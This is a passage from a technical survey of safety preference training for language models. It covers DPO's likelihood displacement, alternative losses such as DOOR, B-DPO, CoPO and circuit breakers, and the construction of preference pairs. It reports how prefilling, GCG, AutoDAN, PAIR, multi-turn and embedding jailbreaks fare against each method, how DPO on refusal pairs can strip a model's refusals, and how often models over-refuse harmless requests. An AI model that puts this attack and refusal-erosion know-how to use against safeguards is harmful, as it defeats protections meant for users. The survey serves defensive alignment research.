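Because DPO rewards only the gap between two answers, both can become less likely, which makes other answers more likely. Suppose the model responds to the school-network request with a polite refusal 40% of the time, a curt refusal 30% and the break-in advice 30%, and the preference pair ranks the polite refusal above the curt one. Training might lower the polite refusal to 20% and the curt one to 3%, and raise the advice to 77%. The refusals' log-probabilities have then changed by −0.69 and −2.30, so the gap between them has grown by 1.61 in favor of the polite one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

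Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and they produced it using prompts that asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Pairs with opposite meanings did less damage. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", it still lost probability, but the gains went to variants such as "yes".

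The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$, and each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$ of its own. The token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so each token's score changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

An invented example with two-number vectors makes the effect visible. Let the first number stand for agreement and the second for brevity, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 1.5). Most of the disagreement has cancelled out, since both words disagree, and what remains is chiefly brevity. One full step in this direction adds 1 to the score of "No", subtracts 1.5 from that of "Never" and adds 2 to that of "Yes". If the three began with probabilities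 of 60%, 10% and 30%, they end with about 42%, 0.6% and 57%. "No" is now far ahead of "Never", as the training intended, and the model usually answers "Yes". (The example keeps the token vectors fixed, whereas the analysis by Razin and colleagues lets them change too.)

### Finding the pairs that cause it

Answers are normally longer than one token. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

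$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is zero when the two sums are the same, negative when they point in different directions, and positive when $H_l$ points the same way as $H_w$ and is longer. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answer should lose. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden representation freely and sets several coefficients to one, so the score needed testing.

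Razin and colleagues ranked general preference data by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden representations predicted the losses.

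Their safety experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, they sampled two answers from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

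Pairs of two refusals tended to have high CHES scores, as did pairs of two non-refusals. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Razin and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability, prevented this drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (in a version of CHES that corrects for length) raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again. DPO on a separate set of answers with human labels needed no filter, so the problem came from the pairs rather than from using DPO on safety data.

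### Refusing after a bad start

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is badly suited to teaching refusal even with sensible pairs, partly because the weight in its gradient shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows. In the earlier numerical example, three quarters of the gap came from suppressing the break-in advice, yet the upward push on the refusal had dropped to about a quarter of its initial strength. Ordinary supervised training would have kept raising the refusal's probability.

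DPO has no term that limits the probability of answers that appear in neither half of a preference pair. If the model's internal workings link such an answer to the preferred one, or link it inversely to the rejected one, training may accidentally make it more likely, which is likelihood displacement described in terms of the gradient.

Their alternative, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), gives each answer a loss of its own. In the notation used so far,

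$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta\big(y_w \mid x,\, y_l^{1:k}\big) \;-\; \tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_l^{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $k$ varies at random. The first term teaches the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. For the school-network question, the text might already contain the opening of the break-in advice, and the model has to continue with "Sorry, I can't help with that". The second term, negative preference optimisation, unlearns the harmful answer by lowering its probability relative to the reference model. It has the same form as the term with which NCA lowers a rejected answer.

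A weighted version, W-DOOR, focuses the refusal training on the tokens most important to a refusal. Each token's weight is $(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{1/\tau}$, the ratio of its probability under an ideally safe model to its probability under the reference model, raised to a power that $\tau$ controls. Words such as "cannot" get much larger weights than filler. No ideally safe model exists, so Zhao and colleagues used a DPO-trained model instead. That model had evidently learned which words make a refusal, even if DPO hadn't made them likely enough.

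The training data combined 400 harmful prompts with ordinary instructions to protect general ability. These results are for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. AutoDAN searches for attacks in fluent language.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn attack | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
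| Supervised refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Prefilling attacks provide the clearest support for the gradient argument, since three times as many succeed after DPO as after supervised training. Zhao and colleagues also measured the probabilities directly and found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned the words of the safe answer a lower probability than the original model had. However, DPO and supervised training perform about equally well against GCG and AutoDAN, so whatever DPO does wrong matters less for those attacks.

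None of the training did much to stop multi-turn attacks, which lead up to the harmful request over several messages. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, these attacks succeeded less often against DPO (44.6%) than against DOOR (52.5%), and least often against W-DOOR (34.7%). XSTest mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with harmful ones, but Zhao and colleagues counted refusals only on the harmless questions. W-DOOR refused more of these than the original model did. The refusal rate is oddly high even for the original model, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages. Zhao and colleagues also prepared the GCG, AutoDAN and multi-turn attacks against the original model and reused them on the trained ones. Meade and colleagues searched for attacks against each model separately, which is a tougher test.

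### Balancing the two answers

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* keeps DPO's single sigmoid but changes how strongly the loss weights each answer in a pair. The researchers suspected that a model often "comprehends" one answer better than the other and then overfits to the one it comprehends better. They measure comprehension by estimating mutual information, $I(x,y)$, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about each token of the answer.

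A preliminary experiment split the preference pairs at the median gap in mutual information and ran DPO on each half. The unbalanced half produced wider reward margins in training but less safe models. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.28 percentage points on one safety benchmark and 4 on another. These differences are modest, but they are a reason not to treat the training margin as a measure of safety.

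Balanced DPO, or B-DPO, multiplies the implicit rewards of the two answers by

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The better-understood answer gets the smaller weight, and $\alpha$, set to 1.5 in the paper, controls how much smaller. If the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight is about 0.52 and the rejected answer's is about 1.48. A further factor restores the gradient to its overall size under ordinary DPO.

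Some of the safety results, as percentages of safe responses:

| Model and test | Before training | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, plain harmful requests | 80.51% | 84.03% | 92.01% |
| Qwen2-7B, GCG | 97.37% | 93.54% | 98.59% |
| Qwen2-7B, PAIR | 58.00% | 76.00% | 80.00% |
| Mistral-7B, plain harmful requests | 47.12% | 70.29% | 73.48% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 76.97% | 65.25% | 81.82% |
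| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 32.00% | 72.00% | 80.00% |

PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On each model, a single DPO training run made PAIR much less successful but GCG more successful. B-DPO improved on DPO in every row, but the PAIR test had only 50 prompts, so the 4-point gain on Qwen2 amounts to two prompts. On plain requests to Qwen2, the weights alone (85.30%) and the rescaling factor alone (86.58%) each produced little of the improvement, while the two together reached 92.01%. The researchers used only the harmful questions in XSTest, so B-DPO's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

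B-DPO's success is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' explanation. On harmful prompts, the models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe answer, so B-DPO typically weakens the push towards the refusal and strengthens the push away from the harmful answer, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues would prescribe. The two methods may help for different reasons, since B-DPO's training used 20,000 pairs, half of them on harmless prompts, and its tests included no prefilling. Nobody has run the two methods side by side.

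### Why the results differ

The composition of the pairs explains much of the difference. Falcon was trained on pairs of a safe answer and a less safe one, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer mostly made harmful text less likely. Razin and colleagues used pairs that mostly contained two refusals, so the rejected answer whose probability fell was usually itself a refusal.

Another reason is that a model can score well for harmlessness while its preferred answers become less likely. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models, first on general instructions and then on safety pairs. DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, but it increased over-refusal and reduced the quality of the models' writing. The researchers tracked the likelihood of the preferred answers in one of the models, Gemma-2, and found that it fell markedly. A harmlessness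 test checks only whether the harmful answer is gone, so a good refusal, a needless one and gibberish all score the same.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse in Hausa, first through supervised training and then through DPO. After DPO, they refused every harmful test prompt and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, but 94–95% of the refusals were in poor Hausa. After supervised training alone, 32% to 45% of responses to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality, depending on the data. The preference loss did not penalize poor Hausa as long as the refusal stayed ahead of the compliant answer.

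The model's starting point also matters. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) worked with a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model that readily complied with harmful requests. They tried DPO three times across two generations of the model, and it never learned to refuse. In one attempt, the reward margin reached a perfect 1.0 during training, but the model's answers did not change. This is probably because DPO compares the probabilities of two given texts, whether or not the model would ever write either. Raising a refusal's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion adds 6.9 to its log-probability, but no user would see the difference. Supervised training on refusals did work. On 218 held-out prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety rate had a lower bound of 94.1%.

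These results suggest using DPO to sharpen refusals that a model can already produce, alongside something that anchors the absolute probability of those refusals. The anchor can be a supervised stage before DPO or a supervised term in the loss. Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a different one in their loss, Suan, which adds to the preference term a penalty of $\log\cosh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(x,y)\big)$ for each of the two answers. The penalty grows as an answer's probability moves away from its reference value in either direction, so the preferred answer can no longer fall below its reference probability without penalty. Models trained with Suan were nearly as harmless as those trained with DPO, over-refused less and wrote better, but Cherednichenko and Klypa have not yet tested the loss against adversarial jailbreaks.

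## How are the rejected answers chosen or constructed?

Preference training lowered refusal rates when both answers in most pairs were refusals, so the source of the rejected answer matters a great deal. Developers can sample several answers from one model and have a judge rank them. They can also ask one model for both a good and a bad answer, pair a safe model's answer with an unsafe model's, or rewrite a bad answer into a better one. The model learns from any difference between the two texts that lowers the loss, and each method leaves some differences unrelated to safety.

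### Sampling and ranking

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical method. For safety prompts, the developers sampled several answers from their model, had another model score each one from 1 to 5 for safety, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because their model could otherwise learn to favor answers for their length rather than their safety.

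Both answers share one model's vocabulary and style, so they differ mainly in the qualities the judge rewards. The label therefore reflects the judgments of the judge and of whoever wrote its scoring instructions, including any bias the judge has toward a particular tone or format.

If the sampled answers are equally bad, the label is close to noise. In an example from *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a user wants to call someone an offensive name, and both answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model help. The same model, acting as judge, gave one answer a 58% chance of being better, and it was less confident than that on most pairs. A preference model trained on its labels agreed with people about harmlessness on only 35.6% of test pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, as the LLM-jp developers did, avoids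 many of these near-ties.

### Opposite instructions

Yang and colleagues' solution, contrastive distillation, runs the same conversation through the model twice, once with a note that the assistant's reply is harmless and once with a note that it is harmful. The method automatically labels the first reply as preferred and the second as rejected. They wrote 16 pairs of notes and kept the wording within each pair as similar as possible, so that the replies would differ mainly in harmfulness.

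Here the label comes from the person who wrote the instructions, and nobody checks the replies. The remaining differences include whatever the model associates with the word "harmful". In the example about the offensive name, the reply written to be harmful encourages the user while admitting that the claim has no justification. Models don't normally comply with bad requests this way.

GPT-4 judged contrastive distillation's answers more harmless than those from judge-ranked training in 84.8% of comparisons when the 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, but in only 60.3% when a 30-billion-parameter model did. Much of the advantage therefore came from the weakness of the smaller judge. The preference models trained on the contrastive pairs agreed with people on only 52.4% and 55.9% of harmlessness test pairs. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive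 Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that instructing a model to be good does not guarantee the better answer, and adds a step in which the model scores both answers.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) still uses a version of this idea. The developers used a system prompt to make the model refuse, then treated that refusal as the preferred answer and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one. They had also tried refusals written by people, but the model assigned these such low probabilities that training on them made it refuse too much and lose other abilities.

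### A safe model against an unsafe one

Another source of rejected answers is a model trained to comply with almost any request. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) used one to build a DPO baseline for its own method, which rewards a model according to 167 written checks. For 1,600 harmful prompts, the preferred answer came from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the rejected answer came from an "uncensored" version of the same model, in which a developer had undone Meta's safety training. The label depended only on which model wrote the answer, so the Instruct model's answer was preferred even if it complied with the harmful request.

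They then trained the uncensored model on these pairs. Before training, it gave unsafe answers to between 41% and 91% of the prompts in each of six safety benchmarks. After 800 steps of DPO, the average attack success rate was 18.4% on those benchmarks and 43.0% on a suite of jailbreaks. QA-LIGN's rates were 18.7% and 51.8% after 100 steps. DPO did little against AutoDAN, which still succeeded 80.3% of the time. The DPO model refused 2.7% of harmless prompts on a test of over-refusal, compared with 18.7% for the Instruct model whose answers it had learned to prefer.

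Two models differ in more than safety. A safe answer may be strict and brief and an unsafe one detailed, as *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* notes. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such a habit gives away. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' answers that have some surface feature, a rule that looks only at that feature can pick out the preferred answer with accuracy

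$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Suppose 20% of the safe model's answers and 80% of the unsafe model's contain a numbered list. Picking the answer without a list, and guessing when both or neither have one, then identifies the safe model's answer 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this. If both answers are sampled from one model instead, they are equally likely to contain a list before a judge chooses between them.

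Curci and colleagues tested general ability, using a larger model's answers as the preferred ones and a smaller model's as the rejected ones. These two-model datasets slightly lowered the average benchmark score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on average, while judge-ranked answers from many models raised it by 4.8 points.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, provide the main evidence on safety. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 prompts, then tested each on 100 harmful requests. These are the averages over the six models:

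| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Source of the label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice from an existing dataset | The model's own | Assumed | 56.5% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | Assumed | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Assumed | 53.8% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28.3% |
| Better answer in the original dataset | Worse answer in the original dataset | People | 25.7% |
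| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | Reward model | 22.2% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | Reward model | 14.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. However, the three worst methods also did not check that the preferred answer was the safer one. Among methods that used the reward model, training on a model's own answers beat training on the 11-model pool by about 8 points. On a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the 11-model pool did as well or better for every model. Models trained on their own answers evidently often avoided harm without explicitly refusing.

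### Minimal rewrites

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, try to remove irrelevant differences between the two answers by editing. In their method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes the rejected answer, and a stronger model revises it as lightly as possible to produce the preferred one. In one example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and otherwise keeps the outline.

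The method assumes that every revision is an improvement, so it labels the original answer as rejected and the revision as preferred. The two answers can still differ in irrelevant ways. For example, the restaurant revision also adds a line about Paris as a culinary capital and drops a closing question to the user.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared four kinds of answer pairs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 32,000 general prompts. The table shows the share of tokens the two answers in a pair had in common and the gain on MixEval-Hard, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

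| Pairs | Shared tokens | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two other models' answers, ranked | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Stronger model's answer preferred to the model's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

APO-zero replaces DPO's loss with $-\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)) + \sigma(\hat r(x,y_l))$, so it raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one separately. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the CLAIR pairs and the pairs in the last row, which suggests that the light editing explains the difference in results. But the gains are noisy. On a later version of the test, CLAIR gained 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero.

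Close pairs risk likelihood displacement under DPO, which helps explain why CLAIR might need a different loss. Suppose a refusal to the school-network question leaks one working step, and an editor cuts that step. The two texts are identical up to the cut, so the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel in the DPO loss and the training signal comes only from the tokens that follow. This is ideal for isolating the leak, but it risks displacement because the model chooses between the two continuations from the same hidden representation. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw DPO's rewards on held-out pairs start high and then drop.

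Razin and colleagues found that edit distance predicts that danger poorly, so a light edit may be safe if the hidden representations differ enough. Editing also has a limit in safety training: a light edit can fix a refusal that reveals some harmful details, but it can't turn a full set of break-in instructions into a refusal. The main tests of CLAIR include no safety benchmark.

### Changing the picture and keeping the answer

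For models that read images, the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on the picture. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset built around such cases. In one example, the user asks how to configure "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a long distance. The model should give photography advice if the picture shows camera lenses and refuse if it shows rifle parts.

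Wu and colleagues built the pairs with Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model. The model first wrote questions to go with sampled images, guided by examples from human red-teamers, and the researchers kept questions that were harmless as text. The model then wrote instructions for changing each picture so that the picture and question together would switch between safe and unsafe, and an image-editing model carried them out. Some edits removed a danger and others introduced one. If every edited picture had been on the safe side, a model could have learned to look for traces of editing. Finally, three judge models voted on whether each picture and question was safe, and the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe verdict.

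Of the dataset's 53,101 requests, 20,230 come from 10,115 pairs of pictures. Every request also has an ordinary preference pair. Nine models answered each request, and two reward models scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The answer with the best combined score became the preferred one, and one of the other eight was picked at random as the rejected one.

The picture pairs need a loss of their own, called CoPO. Let $q$ be the question, $m$ the picture that goes with the answer $y$, and $m'$ its edited counterpart. With $\Delta$ again the change in log-probability relative to the reference model,

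$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(m,q,y) - \Delta(m',q,y)\big]\Big)$$

DPO compares two answers to one request, whereas CoPO compares one answer under two pictures. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a refusal by 5 when the picture shows rifle parts and by 4 when it shows lenses. The DPO loss for the rifle request falls, even though the model has mostly learned to refuse the question in general. With $\beta = 0.1$, the CoPO loss is about 0.64, barely below its starting value of 0.69. It falls to 0.13 only when the refusal's log-probability rises by 20 more with the rifle picture than with the lens picture. When the answer being compared is a helpful one about lenses, the same loss makes it less likely with the rifle picture than with the lens picture.

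DPO's derivation does not apply to CoPO because CoPO's two inputs differ. Their normalising sums need not cancel, and the quantity inside the sigmoid is no longer a difference between two Bradley–Terry rewards. The full objective adds CoPO and a small supervised term to the DPO loss. The supervised term helps keep the preferred answer likely.

Wu and colleagues compared their dataset with four others. Each cell gives the average percentage of safe responses on eight benchmarks, then the average score on three tests of general ability.

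| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 / 46.9 | 80.8 / 56.8 | 92.0 / 66.3 |
| Supervised stage only | 87.1 / 46.7 | 89.0 / 55.5 | 90.5 / 64.6 |
| + RLHF-V | 87.2 / 46.1 | 89.4 / 55.9 | 90.2 / 63.8 |
| + MM-RLHF | 95.5 / 46.4 | 93.9 / 56.0 | 93.0 / 62.3 |
| + SPA-VL | 93.8 / 45.7 | 94.6 / 54.9 | 95.3 / 62.3 |
| + Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 / 46.4 | 96.1 / 55.3 | 94.8 / 63.3 |
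| + ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 / 46.0 | 96.9 / 57.6 | 96.4 / 65.7 |

Training on ContraSafe-VL gives every model its highest average safety score, but only by 0.8 to 1.4 points over the next-best dataset. The lead is 2.7 to 4.2 points on VLSBench, which focuses on dangers in the picture. On a jailbreak benchmark, SPA-VL did better for Qwen3-VL (84.3% against 79.6%). General ability held up well on the two newer models, but on Qwen2-VL three of the four other datasets preserved it slightly better. Wu and colleagues also report less over-refusal with ContraSafe-VL than with the other datasets.

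All the preference runs started from a model already fine-tuned with supervision on ContraSafe-VL, and only the last run used CoPO, so the table compares combinations of training data and method. A separate experiment on Qwen2-VL gives better evidence about the effect of the pictures. Replacing each counterpart picture with a random crop of the original, while keeping CoPO, worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal. Removing both the picture pairs and CoPO also worsened it. Wu and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers.

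The tests are also partly circular, because one of the three judges that labelled the training requests also graded the safety tests, and another counted the refusals. Training may therefore have taught the model those two judges' standards.

### How different should the two answers be?

Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. When pairs combined an answer from GPT-4o with one from the model being trained, the classifier separated them almost perfectly. On those pairs, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, but the model stayed unsafe. Across their datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs that it could barely separate may have contained too little information about safety or had contradictory labels.

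Developers need not avoid separable pairs because of that pattern. A pair can be separable for the right reason, as when one answer is a refusal and the other a set of instructions. But it is hard to know what makes a given pair separable. Wang and colleagues tried matching average lengths, removing formatting marks and pairing answers of equal relevance. These changes moved the model's attack success rate from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53% respectively, so the shortcut, if there was one, was something else.

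*DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that separates wanted from unwanted differences between the chosen and rejected answers. It divides the gap between their reward model scores by their total distance, which combines edit distance with the gap in their probabilities under the reference model. For the same reward gap, a pair scores higher when its answers are closer together.

Work on code and mathematics suggests that larger differences between preferred and rejected answers may help. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o's correct programs as the preferred answers and varied which model wrote the incorrect ones. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of test problems after training with rejected programs from a model of its own size, and 63.3% with those from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model's failures were often near misses to which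 the reference model already assigned high probability. Gibberish of the same length added little, so the rejected answer still has to resemble an attempt at the task.

This does not necessarily contradict the advice to use a model's own answers, because Cai and colleagues never took both answers in a pair from the model being trained. Their weaker condition, which paired a GPT-4o answer with the model's own, was among the arrangements that also did badly in Wang and colleagues' safety tests. Unit tests had also confirmed that every rejected program was wrong, but the safety labels had no comparable check.

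*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that, after training on mathematics, a wider gap in ability between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers improved results on science and coding but made little difference to results on mathematics. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged gaps in reasoning quality matched or beat training on all 16,500. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answer matters most, and that once the two answers differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little.

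For safety training, the evidence favours pairs of answers that differ greatly in harmfulness and little in everything else. Ranking the model's own answers is the best-tested way to get such pairs, provided the sampled answers include both safe and harmful ones. When the model never complies with a prompt, as happened with most of the harmful prompts given to Apertus-8B, developers have to obtain the harmful answer using another model, an instruction to misbehave, or an attack.

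## Can contrast inside the model's hidden layers be combined with preferences?

It can, but the benefit depends on the model. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) added a preference term to a defence that acts on hidden representations, the vectors of activations that a model computes for each token at each layer. Against an attacker that adapted to each model, the addition made one model safer and another less safe.

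Neither the defence they built on nor its main contrastive successor uses preference pairs. Both sort training texts into harmful and benign, then treat the hidden-layer representations of the two groups differently.

### Circuit breaking

Refusal training leaves a model able to write the harmful answer, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still obtain that answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disable the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever prompt led to them. With this approach, a developer has to cover the kinds of harmful answer, which is easier than covering every possible attack.

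Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one with small trainable adapters. Both read the same text, and two losses compare their hidden representations at selected layers. Write $h$ for the frozen copy's representation and $h'$ for the trained copy's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{break}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\mathrm{harm}},\, h'_{\mathrm{harm}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \lVert h_{\mathrm{ben}} - h'_{\mathrm{ben}} \rVert_2$$

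The first loss applies to harmful text. It uses the cosine between the original and new representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new representation away from the original direction. If the original is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the loss is 0.96. At (4, −3) the loss is zero, and the maximum in the formula keeps it at zero if the representation turns further. The second loss applies to benign text and keeps its representation close to the original.

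At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{break}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

so training begins with breaking alone and ends with equal weight on both. Zou and colleagues also tried steering harmful representations towards one fixed random direction, but that version failed to converge.

A model like Llama-3 refuses harmful requests, which makes it hard to produce the states that training is supposed to break. The training data therefore left out the request and kept the harmful answer. In the school-network example, the model would read the break-in advice without the question that prompted it. The benign set included refusals so that training would preserve them.

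The average attack success rate over nine kinds of attack and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On Llama-3, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, although the training included no attacks. General ability hardly changed, but Llama-3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user conversations, up from 2.2%. Protection was also weaker for kinds of harm far from the training examples.

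### From pairs of representations to triplets

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that circuit breaking is close to a contrastive loss from 2006. The older loss pulls matching items together and pushes non-matching items apart until the distance between them reaches a set margin. In circuit breaking, the two items are the old and new representations of one text, and they count as matching if the text is benign and non-matching if it is harmful. With a distance of $1-\cos$ and a margin of 1, the pushing term is $\max(0,\ 1-(1-\cos))$, which is the breaking loss.

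Seen this way, circuit breaking has two gaps. It moves harmful representations away from their old positions without giving them a common destination, and nothing keeps them apart from the benign ones. Simko, Sachan and colleagues filled both gaps with a triplet loss, which requires an item to be closer to one thing than to another by at least a margin. Let $c$ be the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch, and $d$ a distance:

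$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_{\mathrm{harm}}, c) - d(h'_{\mathrm{harm}}, h_{\mathrm{harm}}) + m_{\mathrm{harm}}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ben}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_{\mathrm{ben}}, h_{\mathrm{ben}}) - d(h'_{\mathrm{ben}}, c) + m_{\mathrm{ben}}\big)$$

The first loss draws harmful representations into one cluster and away from their old positions. The second keeps each benign representation near its old position and away from the harmful cluster. Both losses measure distance with a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, and the margins were 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for benign text. For example, a harmful representation that is 200 from the centre of the cluster and 1,000 from its old position has a loss of 200 − 1,000 + 1,500 = 700. Training keeps moving it until it is 1,500 farther from its old position than from the centre. A third term, a KL penalty, keeps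 the model's output probabilities on benign text close to the original ones.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues argued that preference training separates safe from harmful prompts as a by-product. Here the separation is itself the target.

### Searching for hard negatives inside the model

A safety-trained model mostly refuses plain harmful requests, so the representations they evoke may reveal little about how it behaves when an attack works. Simko, Sachan and colleagues therefore added an attack inside the model:

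1. Pick a random layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model, and insert a small linear module that alters the representations passing through it.
2. Train the module to make harmful answers more probable, leaving the model's own weights alone.
3. Collect representations of harmful texts with the module in place. These supply 30% of the harmful representations in training, and the undisturbed model supplies the other 70%.
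4. Train the model on the triplet losses, updating the module at every other step. After 30 steps, start again with a new module at another random layer.

This is the minimax scheme of adversarial training with the attack moved into the hidden layers. The researchers define a hard negative as a harmful representation that closely resembles a benign one. But the module's loss rewards only harmful output, so the researchers are assuming the resemblance.

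The training set contained 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples, but no comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In the results for Llama-3-8B below, the embedding attack changes the vectors that the model receives in place of tokens, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two automated judges.

| Defence | Optimised strings (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (StrongREJECT) |
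|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
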